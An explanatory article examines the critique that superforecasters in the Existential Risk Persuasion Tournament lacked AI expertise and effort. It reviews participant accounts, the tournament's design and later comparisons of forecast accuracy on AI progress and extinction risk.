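# The critique that superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lacked AI expertise and engagement

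## What was the tournament, and what did it find about AI?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting study that asked specialists and skilled generalists, known as superforecasters, how likely AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers were to kill much or all of humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), headed by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, ran it from June to October 2022. The superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI specialists gave 3%. Some participants, and readers on forums that discussed the results, objected that many superforecasters knew little about machine learning or had not tried very hard, so their low estimate should carry little weight.

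### The superforecasters' record

The idea of a superforecaster grew out of a competition that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers assigned probabilities to questions about world affairs, and researchers scored their accuracy. The competition showed that such scoring can identify people who forecast substantially better than the baselines, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. According to a post by FRI and Bridget Williams, the XPT's superforecasters were either people whom a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues had given that label or top performers in later short-run tournaments run by the company Good Judgment Inc.

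That record comes from questions such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, or whether a certain country would see protests. Karger gave these examples in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Most of the questions resolved within about two years. Nobody has a scored record on questions about 2100, and FRI acknowledged this from the start. In its post on the AI results, written with Rose Hadshar, FRI cautions that there is "limited evidence" that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical subjects like AI, to long horizons, or to events unlike those of the past.

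The superforecasters' views mattered because they provided an outside check on the specialists. Before 2022, the best-known estimates of extinction risk came from people who study the subject, often one person at a time. For example, *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, included a table of his own estimates that other writers cited often. Readers who suspected that people enter the field because they are already worried had no independent estimates to compare with these. The superforecasters had a public record of accurate forecasts on some subjects, and most had no career in AI safety to defend. If they considered the arguments and still gave much lower estimates than the specialists, that was some reason to think the specialists' estimates were too high.

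Researchers have since used the XPT forecasts in their own work. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, calls them "the gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, though he adds that they need not be correct. His conclusions shift a good deal depending on whether he uses the superforecasters' figures or the experts'. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the 0.38% as one of its scenarios for AI and names it "Nothing Ever Changes".

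### How the tournament worked

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, people make predictions and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A few months before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this method suits existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The XPT was an attempt to get round these problems.

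The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Published accounts, including FRI's own, disagree on the size of each group. Hadshar's post gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its table of AI forecasts includes answers from 88 superforecasters, more than its stated total. Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and records that 89 superforecasters completed the pre-tournament survey.

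Participants went through four stages on an online platform. They first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, mixing experts from all the fields, and asked them to discuss and revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged the teams so that each group of superforecasters argued with a group of experts. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Throughout, participants wrote out their reasons, more than five million words in total, and each team compiled a wiki page with the best case for its median forecast, the case for going higher or lower, and its members' remaining disagreements.

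The tournament had 59 questions. FRI counted 172 when it later scored the tournament, presumably because it treated each date and sub-question separately. Everyone had to answer the core questions on catastrophe and extinction, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could answer more.

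FRI directly rewarded persuasion, as the tournament's name suggests, and accuracy. Cash prizes went to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. FRI also set money aside to reward accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve by 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters the highest expected payment when they report their true beliefs. The standard example is a squared-error penalty. Someone who believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q* can expect a penalty of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

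Such a rule doesn't help with questions about 2100, because a forecaster will not change her answer today for a few dollars at the end of the century, and after extinction there would be nobody left to pay. For the long-run questions, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers. Each participant gave her own belief, her guess at the superforecasters' answer, and her guess at the experts' answer. Suppose she thinks the risk is 1%, expects the superforecasters to say 0.5%, and expects the experts to say 4%. Her score depends on how close the 0.5% and the 4% are to the groups' real answers, which she cannot see.

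The theory is that if the target group is well informed, the best way to guess its answer is to work out the question itself. Karger and his colleagues had tested this on 1,500 members of the public, split evenly into three groups, using short-run questions with checkable answers. One group had no incentive, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two groups with incentives did about equally well, and both beat the group without one. But the choice of target matters a great deal. Karger gave the example of someone paid to guess a random New Yorker's view on a hard question, who might sensibly answer 50%.

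The XPT's headline numbers, as Karger explained to Rodriguez and Harris, are mostly the participants' own beliefs, the only one of the three answers that carried no reward. Hadshar's post lists among the tournament's strengths that the forecasts "were incentivized", but nobody stood to gain or lose money on whether 0.38% was a careful figure. This matters to the dispute about how much effort participants made.

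Participants who scored well on the reciprocal questions gave lower estimates of AI risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%. This might mean the better judges were less worried, but the evidence is weak because the experts' figure comes from five people. The superforecasters' advantage over the experts also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, and FRI itself pointed out that superforecasters are a small social circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

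### Who the experts were

FRI recruited experts by writing to academic departments, research labs, think tanks and organisations that work on existential risk, asking its contacts to pass on the invitation, and advertising on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publication record and work history, and a third rater settled their disagreements. FRI took more AI experts than experts in fields such as climate because more of the questions concerned AI. About 30 AI experts gave the forecasts that are now widely quoted.

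The experts varied widely in seniority. Williams counted eight graduate students and one professor among the 14 biology specialists. Karger called the whole group a "convenience sample" and accepted that it was probably younger than most people picture experts to be. The group also leaned heavily towards effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and many of whom rank extinction from AI among the world's most pressing problems. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) quoted the full report's finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

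This weakens the 3% figure more than the 0.38% figure. Someone who discounts the superforecasters for not knowing AI is left with a few dozen volunteers, many of whom may have come to the tournament already worried. Karger thought selection could also have worked in other directions. The most alarmed experts may have been too busy to spend four months on the tournament, which would lower the expert figure. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were just wrong, so those who did may have been more concerned than their peers.

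### The numbers

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
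| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and between five and six times theirs for catastrophe. The ratio is larger for nearer dates, and is 200 to 1 for extinction by 2030.

People often confuse these figures with the tournament's estimates of extinction by 2100 from any cause, for which the median was 6% among experts across all fields and 1% among superforecasters. (For catastrophe from any cause, the medians were 20% and 9%.) Karger himself made this mistake in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, after giving the correct AI figures earlier in the conversation. The figures are easier to confuse because 6% was also the AI experts' median for AI extinction at the start of the tournament, before any discussion, though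 the superforecasters' AI median was never 1%.

Part of the gap came from different views about how much AI would change the world. Asked when advanced AI, defined by a long list of capabilities, would arrive, the experts said 2046 and the superforecasters 2060. They differed much more on economic growth. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The disagreement about risk remained when FRI, in a survey after the tournament, asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Judging by these answers, a superforecaster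 who accepted the experts' view of AI progress would still have rated the danger lower than the experts did.

The superforecasters did not dismiss AI risk, even though their estimates of it were low. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the various risks, both they and the experts gave the largest share to AI.

It is also unclear how literally to take any figure this small. FRI asked several hundred members of the public the same question, and their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. It then showed them a list of rare events with known odds and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. A follow-up revealed that some of them had simply picked the lowest number on the list. FRI had not tried this on superforecasters or experts by the time of Karger's interview. They are presumably steadier with small probabilities than the public, but nobody had measured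 how much steadier.

### Four months of argument

FRI had hoped that people who shared their best arguments would end up closer together. The experts' estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the ratio went from twelve to eight, which Karger did not regard as much convergence. He was wary of attributing even that to persuasion, since there was AI news during those months and far more experts than superforecasters dropped out. Forecasts on most other questions moved even less.

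Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version of the results published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, that neither side "materially moved the other's views". They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people mostly look for confirmation of what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will arrive in time to embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This evidence concerns the worried participants and doesn't show how well the superforecasters had understood the arguments they rejected.

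Critics argue that the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because too many of them had not read the arguments about AI closely or could not judge them. Participants' complaints about their teammates lend this some support. So does the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a report on the first questions to resolve, which found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The institute later tested the critics' explanation by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI for a much longer exchange. One tournament result is harder for the critics to explain, because they assume the superforecasters had little to teach the AI experts. The AI experts accounted for most of the change in estimates of AI extinction risk, halving theirs over months that included debates with the superforecasters.

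## Did participants make enough effort?

One call for participants, in *Open Thread 222* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked for people who were familiar with existential risk and could spend about three hours a week on the tournament for a few months, in return for $2,000 to $10,000. Over four months, that comes to roughly 50 hours of reading, writing, arguing and forecasting. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on an early forecast about a pandemic. At that rate, all 59 questions would have taken almost 90 hours before any discussion. Participants didn't have to answer every question, but someone who spent 50 hours on 15 questions would have had little more than three hours for each, and only some of those questions concerned AI.

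The critics' charge is that many people did not put in even this much.

### What participants reported

The most detailed account is *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong by Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster. He thought the first round of persuasion was moderately productive, but that discussion achieved very little after a couple of weeks, though the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. FRI had asked everyone to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would rather have ignored most of the 59 questions and argued about a few points that are very important to AI risk, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He met many superforecasters who suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he never found a way to get them to look closely enough to understand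 why he disagreed.

McCluskey mostly blames the tournament's design. Other participants, commenting online after FRI published the results, described people who had stopped taking part. One said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Another put the figure at about 20% after the first round, with two or three people answering many of the questions, though other groups may have done better. A software engineer spent hours researching his questions at the start, then procrastinated as the months went by and debated much less than he felt he should have. Another participant thought hard about the first round of forecasts, found that nobody on the team, himself included, was discussing anything, and asked to withdraw.

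Superforecasters and experts met only after months of work. One participant recalled that by then they no longer had to post on the forum, as they had when the teams first formed. Effort was therefore probably lowest when the worried experts could first make their case to the superforecasters. The same participant thought this contributed to the deadlock, but that biases on both sides mattered more.

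The online platform also hindered discussion. Damien Laird, another participant, took the exercise seriously enough to publish his own forecasts on his blog, *Mania Riddle*, in March 2023. In a later forum comment, he said he had had many conversations in which both people changed their minds, but he wasn't sure any of them had happened in a comment thread, and he kept wanting to set up calls. Another participant often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast and had only notes to go on. McCluskey had to search many different pages for new comments. He also noticed that people's forecasts were often invisible to others because they had done something in the wrong order, so some participants who seemed absent may have been doing work their teammates could not see.

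Some of the answers people gave were incoherent. One participant saw forecasters give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Someone else, when asked how many humans would ever live in the future, entered a number below 100.

Other participants gave more favorable accounts. One found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages, nearly the opposite of McCluskey's experience. Another said that several forecasters on the team wrote detailed, well-supported reasons and that most of the rest made an acceptable effort. This participant also said that the team discussed AI a lot, but that the discussion didn't change people's minds. An expert who replied to McCluskey believed he had persuaded quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions.

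These accounts can all be true because the participants were on different teams. They come from a self-selected group of roughly a tenth of the 169 participants. Enough of them complained independently to make it likely that poor effort was common, but their comments are not enough to estimate how common.

### Superforecasters or experts?

The man who said that a third of his group took part also wrote that, as he understood it, FRI had counted him as a superforecaster, though he said he wasn't one. If FRI had applied the label that loosely, the 0.38% would not be a median of superforecasters' views alone.

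He was probably mistaken about his own classification. FRI reserved the superforecaster label for people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Volunteers without one applied as experts, and the blog's call for people familiar with existential risk fits that group. The software engineer had also come through the blog, had no forecasting experience, and concluded, to his surprise, that FRI must have classed him as an expert. FRI may have made a clerical error, and at least one other participant got the impression that it had not been very strict in choosing superforecasters. But if the first man was in the expert group, the poor discussion he saw before the third stage would have been among experts, because FRI kept the two groups on separate teams until then.

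Dropout rates point the same way. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Figures that McCluskey took from FRI's full report show a similar difference in persistence. Everyone had to forecast AI extinction, and 88 superforecasters and 71 experts of all kinds did so. The question on the size of the largest AI training run was optional for most people, and 33 superforecasters (more than a third) and 7 experts (less than a tenth) answered it. McCluskey suspected that being outnumbered put mild peer pressure on the AI specialists.

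Staying to the end doesn't show that a participant thought carefully. A superforecaster could have stayed for all four months without reading a serious argument about AI, and an expert who left in July might have spent years on the subject. But anyone who rejects the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast because participants didn't try hard enough has at least as much reason to reject the experts' 3%.

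If 19% of the 89 superforecasters left, that is about 17 people. The headline median for AI extinction includes 88 superforecasters, so it must contain forecasts from some who later dropped out.

### Would careless answers lower the median?

Even if many superforecasters were careless, their median wasn't necessarily too low. The median is the middle answer, so it depends on how many answers fall on each side of it, not how far away they are. An extreme answer, like the forecast of fewer than 100 future humans, could badly distort an average but would hardly move the median. If about as many careless answers fell above the median of 0.38% as below it, removing them all would leave it roughly the same.

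Some kinds of carelessness would have raised the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the risk from AI, such as typing in a round number like 1% or 5%. The background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were 5%. A superforecaster who didn't want to think about AI could have copied that figure. At least one participant did copy others. He was a biology expert, and he admitted that on the AI questions he just went with what everyone else was predicting.

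Carelessness could explain the low median only if the careless superforecasters tended to err in the same direction. They may well have, because superforecasters share a habit of predicting little change. On questions about elections and prices over the next year or two, that is usually the safest guess, and people who make it build up good records. Someone short of time might apply the same rule to AI and write down a tiny probability without reading the arguments. Because these mistakes would all push the estimate down, they would not cancel out, however many people made them.

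We can calculate how many such people there would have to be. Suppose there are *N* superforecasters, and a share *p* of them answered 3% or more. For the median to reach 3%, those *Np* people must make up half of everyone who remains. Only 2*Np* people can therefore remain, so *N*(1 − 2*p*) of the lower answers have to be removed. With *N* = 88 and *p* = 20%, that is about 53 of the roughly 70 answers below 3%. Three quarters of the lower answers would have to be worthless, and all of the higher answers would have to be sound.

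The 20% is purely an illustration. If *p* were 10%, about 70 of the lower answers would have to go, and if it were 30%, about 35. It was probably above zero, since one superforecaster wrote afterwards that he agreed with the experts' 3%. (He thought there was no room for a higher number, because the question required that fewer than 5,000 people survive anywhere on Earth.)

The calculation is more favorable to the critics if we assume that careless participants would have changed their answers to 3% or more after proper study, instead of removing them from the sample. The median reaches 3% once half of the 88 are at or above that level, so with *p* at 20%, only about 26 people have to change their answers. This is closer to what the critics believe, and it isn't absurd to think that 26 superforecasters hadn't really thought about AI. But it assumes that study would have persuaded all 26 of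 the experts' view.

If the superforecasters' estimates were low because they had ignored the arguments, the most active participants should have changed their estimates the most. But the Forecasting Research Institute reported that few minds changed even among that group. This evidence isn't decisive, because someone can post a lot in a poor discussion, and forum activity is a rough measure of understanding. Still, it makes it less likely that a little more participation of the same kind would have closed the gap between superforecasters and experts.

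### Did the more attentive participants see less risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of AI risk than the rest, and the same was true for every other source of catastrophe and extinction. Their prediction scores may partly measure attention, since reading other people's arguments is a good way to learn how they think. If so, the more attentive participants were less worried, which would be the opposite of what the critics suggest.

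But a participant could also score well just by having typical views. If superforecasters assume, without reading anything, that other superforecasters roughly agree with them, one who thinks the risk is 0.3% will predict the others' estimates almost correctly, while one who thinks it is 20% will be far off. When the task was to predict superforecasters' estimates, low estimates and good scores would therefore be correlated even if nobody had made any effort.

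McCluskey worried that the scoring also rewarded groupthink and gave people a reason to ignore evidence that was hard to put into words or verify, though he thought the incentives were too weak for anyone to be sure of their effect. Someone could also predict their colleagues' beliefs about 2100 accurately without having any special knowledge of what 2100 will be like.

### The institute's answer

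Karger addressed the complaints in his 2024 interview with Rodriguez and did not deny them. He had followed the conversations on the platform as they happened, and he thought some were excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He couldn't say how many were of each kind. He said he had seen high-quality engagement from all the groups and poor engagement from some participants at some times.

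His main defence was that critics of any study that asks busy people for their opinions can say the participants should have thought for longer. He believed that the XPT had got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any other study of these topics. That is a good reason to prefer the XPT to a quick survey, but it is less useful for judging whether 0.38% is a considered estimate, because participants could have engaged more than in any other study and still not have engaged enough.

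Karger accepted that attrition was a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but he was not too worried about its effect on the groups' overall estimates. People had given independent forecasts at the start, those who stayed hardly changed theirs, and he thought those who left would not have changed much either. The last point is a guess, but the rest of his argument holds up well. Attrition can't have created the gap between the groups on AI extinction, because the medians were already 0.5% for the superforecasters and 6% for the AI experts before any discussion, and so before most of the dropouts left.

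This addresses only the complaint that participants dropped out. They made their first forecasts before trying to persuade each other, so if the superforecasters started with a careless assumption about AI, it would already have affected the 0.5% figure.

Karger agreed with McCluskey that there should have been fewer questions, and thought that a single topic or a smaller set would have led to better discussion. He would also have given the debates more structure. For its next study, on nuclear risk, FRI surveyed about 100 experts instead of holding another four-month online debate. But for AI, it had a small group spend weeks on that one subject.

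All of these complaints depend on the assumption that more effort would have produced better forecasts, and Karger was not sure that it would have. When Rodriguez asked during the interview whether she should reason her way to the odds of dying from a bee sting or just give a number, he told her that either was fine, because nobody yet knows whether thinking hard about a very small probability gives a better answer than a quick guess.

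## Did superforecasters know too little about AI, and did it matter?

A participant could have worked hard for all four months and still misjudged AI for lack of background knowledge, and McCluskey and others thought many had. They argued that most superforecasters dismissed recent progress in machine learning as hype because they knew little about the field. On this view, the superforecasters therefore expected too little of AI over the coming decades, and so put the risk of extinction too low. But they could have been wrong about the pace of AI and still roughly right about extinction, so each claim needs its own evidence.

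### The belief that AI was hype

McCluskey could see why an intelligent outsider would distrust the news about AI. Anyone who followed the field through headlines had seen 75 years of exaggeration, with human-level machines always about 30 years away. Industries rarely switch quickly from overstating their progress to understating it, but he thought AI had done so. His main success was with someone who found it mysterious how a machine could ever understand causes. McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who gave causal reasoning a mathematical form, and the doubter accepted that the problem might be solvable. (A reader replied that the doubter had a point, because learning causal structure from raw data is still hard.)

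The teams' written summaries support McCluskey's account. One included the view that current AI research was a dead end and that human-level AI would need something better than deep learning. Others noted that AI enthusiasts' earlier predictions had not come true on time. These were arguments for a low forecast, and most members may not have believed them. At least one team also wrote that progress in specific areas was often faster than experts had predicted. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

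In his Astral Codex Ten essay on the results, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside other questions might not be enough for even a clever person to absorb them. One of his readers replied that the arguments contain no difficult mathematics and that a ten-year-old can follow the best-known one, about an AI that wants only to make paperclips. On this view, the superforecasters had understood the arguments and found them implausible. The basic story is simple, but judging how soon such a machine could exist takes some technical knowledge.

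The experts may have lacked that knowledge too. McCluskey didn't notice anyone in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, and wondered whether most of the changes in people's forecasts were "the blind leading the blind". He gave more weight to the growing alarm of leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Alexander also conceded that some of the "AI experts" might be people who make robot arms. Another participant, on the opposite side of the debate, agreed with much of McCluskey's criticism. He found that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with serious critics of their position. Each man saw only some of the teams, but if they are right, both the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% deserve less trust.

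### Is AI different from geopolitics?

A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that superforecasters had beaten CIA analysts who knew more about geopolitics than they did. Much of the evidence for that comparison is classified. The superforecasters in the XPT had also seen the same surveys of AI researchers as everyone else. The commenter wanted to know why the experts had failed to convince them, and didn't think the experts' greater knowledge explained it.

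Someone replied that expertise matters more in forecasting AI than in forecasting politics. People grow up with news about wars and elections, so a generalist starts with a passable idea of how politics works, but in 2022 few people had a similar understanding of AI. Forecasters can also look up how often governments fall or ceasefires hold, but there is no such record for machines more capable than people.

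These are good reasons to defer to specialists about how fast AI will improve. They are weaker reasons to defer to them about extinction, which depends partly on conflict and survival. An AI that set out to kill everyone would have to defeat governments and armies, and someone who builds language models has no special knowledge of how that would go. Several teams made arguments of this kind, which a forecaster can find persuasive without having any opinion about deep learning. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes. To bring the population below 5,000, an AI would have to hunt down people who posed no threat to it.

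*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), a review of AI forecasts, found a similar divide in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the rough size of the largest training run in 2024. His political and cultural predictions mostly failed, including a great surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. This is mainly one man's record, and superforecasters might have done no better on the same questions. Still, it is some evidence that a person can be very good at predicting AI's capabilities but only ordinary at predicting how societies will respond to them.

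### Reasons to doubt the experts' figure

One reader of the results suspected that the experts had stayed close to numbers they had already seen, such as the 5% that recurred in the tournament's background material, and thought superforecasters were better at resisting such anchors and at noticing that most of the estimates came from one community. Anchors can also lower estimates. A participant who put the risk of extinction at 22% thought many people were reluctant to go above 10%, the figure in Ord's book, because they saw it as the highest respectable answer.

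Another participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had copied the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of several conditions that must all hold for disaster to follow. The participant suspected that this method tends to give about 5% whatever the true risk, because people who can't picture a condition clearly put its probability closer to 50%. For example, six conditions at 60% each give 4.7%.

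The same reader raised self-selection, a particular worry for a group with so many effective altruists. Only 17% of the researchers invited to a large 2022 survey on AI replied, and he expected the median would fall if everyone did, because worried people are more likely to answer. Karger was somewhat reassured that the XPT experts' figures resembled those in earlier work. But if the earlier studies also attracted worried people, the figures would be similar whether or not they were right.

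Karger declined to choose between the groups when he spoke to Rodriguez and Harris. He said superforecasters have a record of accuracy in ordinary times, but people at the frontier of AI may be a better guide if AI is changing the world quickly. He also warned against choosing a number between the two groups' estimates, because the right answer may not lie between them.

Some forecasters with strong records have given higher estimates. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a team known for winning forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) at 25% by 2100, against the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a takeover could leave most people alive and Samotsvety's figure assumed that no other catastrophe came before advanced AI. The group also has close ties to effective altruism,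 so it is a poor check on the experts. One person who compared the two groups in an EA Forum reply guessed that Samotsvety had spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology. If so, its estimate is what the critics would expect from superforecasters who knew more about AI, though the members' prior beliefs could explain it equally well.

### How the AI forecasts turned out

The superforecasters' expectations for AI soon looked too low. FRI put their forecasts into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which uses hardware prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI. With their forecasts, the model's median date for this was about 2090, while Cotra estimated 2050 in 2020 and revised this to 2040 in 2022. By the time FRI published the comparison, the amount of computation a dollar could buy was already outside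 the superforecasters' 90% range. When FRI asked them directly, they gave transformative AI by 2070 a 3.75% chance, although their own inputs implied roughly 35%. They may have distrusted Cotra's model or never compared the two answers.

The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million, though only seven experts answered. Alexander noted that GPT-4 had probably already cost around $60 million. Karger expected both forecasts to prove too low, and the superforecasters' to be further off.

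The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four were about tests of AI ability: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

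| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

All four results surprised both groups, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities each group gave them. The experts would then have given the whole set about a 1 in 500 chance, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. The evidence would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1.

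That is too strong, because the results are closely related. The same advances in language models raised the scores on all of these tests, and a superforecaster who had learned of the MATH result early would have raised her forecast for the Olympiad too. If one fact had settled all four questions, they would count as a single question, and the ratio would be somewhere between 2 and 4. Someone who initially gave the two groups' views even odds would end up about 75% confident in the experts' view at a ratio of 3, and over 98% confident at a ratio of 65. The right ratio is somewhere in between, and any ratio in that range favors the experts.

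Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of the educated public did far worse than either. The experts missed by more on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

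In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were closer in AI, where change came quickly. Some of their advantage on AI may come from a general tendency to expect progress in their own field. That possibility makes the four results weaker evidence that the specialists knew something the superforecasters didn't, though the superforecasters' AI forecasts were still less accurate.

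A good forecast may also not have required much technical knowledge. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse over the 38 questions than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Nardo thinks the people who predicted AI capabilities well did so largely by taking steady trends seriously, even when the conclusion sounded like science fiction. A superforecaster could have done that without knowing how to train a neural network. The suspicion McCluskey described, that the trend was hype, may have hurt superforecasters' predictions more than ignorance of the technical details.

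### Later forecasts of AI

FRI has since compared the two groups again through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), it surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists. The rest worked in industry, economics or think tanks, so the comparison is only a rough test of how technical knowledge affects forecasts.

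Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including several from this panel, with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it by less. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most of the panel, but he also forecast too low a score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He expected AI systems to reach 32% by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

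Todd also gives a reason not to expect too much from technical expertise. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The researchers surely knew more about machine learning than most people in the XPT, but their median forecast was off by nearly three decades.

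Superforecasters were less skeptical than experts and the public on at least one AI question. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported when LEAP's members expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services but was citing FRI's figures. By July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had found the best systems about level with superforecasters, though not clearly ahead. All three groups' predictions may have been too late, but the superforecasters' were the closest. Superforecasters know more about forecasting than most AI experts do, which suggests that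 predicting when AI will master a task requires knowledge of the task as well as of AI.

### Would better AI forecasts have meant a higher estimate of the risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute found no sign that more accurate forecasters were more worried, though we would expect them to be if underestimating AI led people to underestimate the danger. It divided participants into quarters by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The accuracy scores presumably cover hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so they could hide a link between people's AI forecasts and their estimates of AI risk.

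Karger had expected an unclear result. He told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found few short-run questions on which their medians differed much. He explained that an exponential curve looks much like a flat line early on. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks. It adds that someone could predict the same scores and still expect human-level AI much later if they thought the benchmarks were a poor measure of progress towards it.

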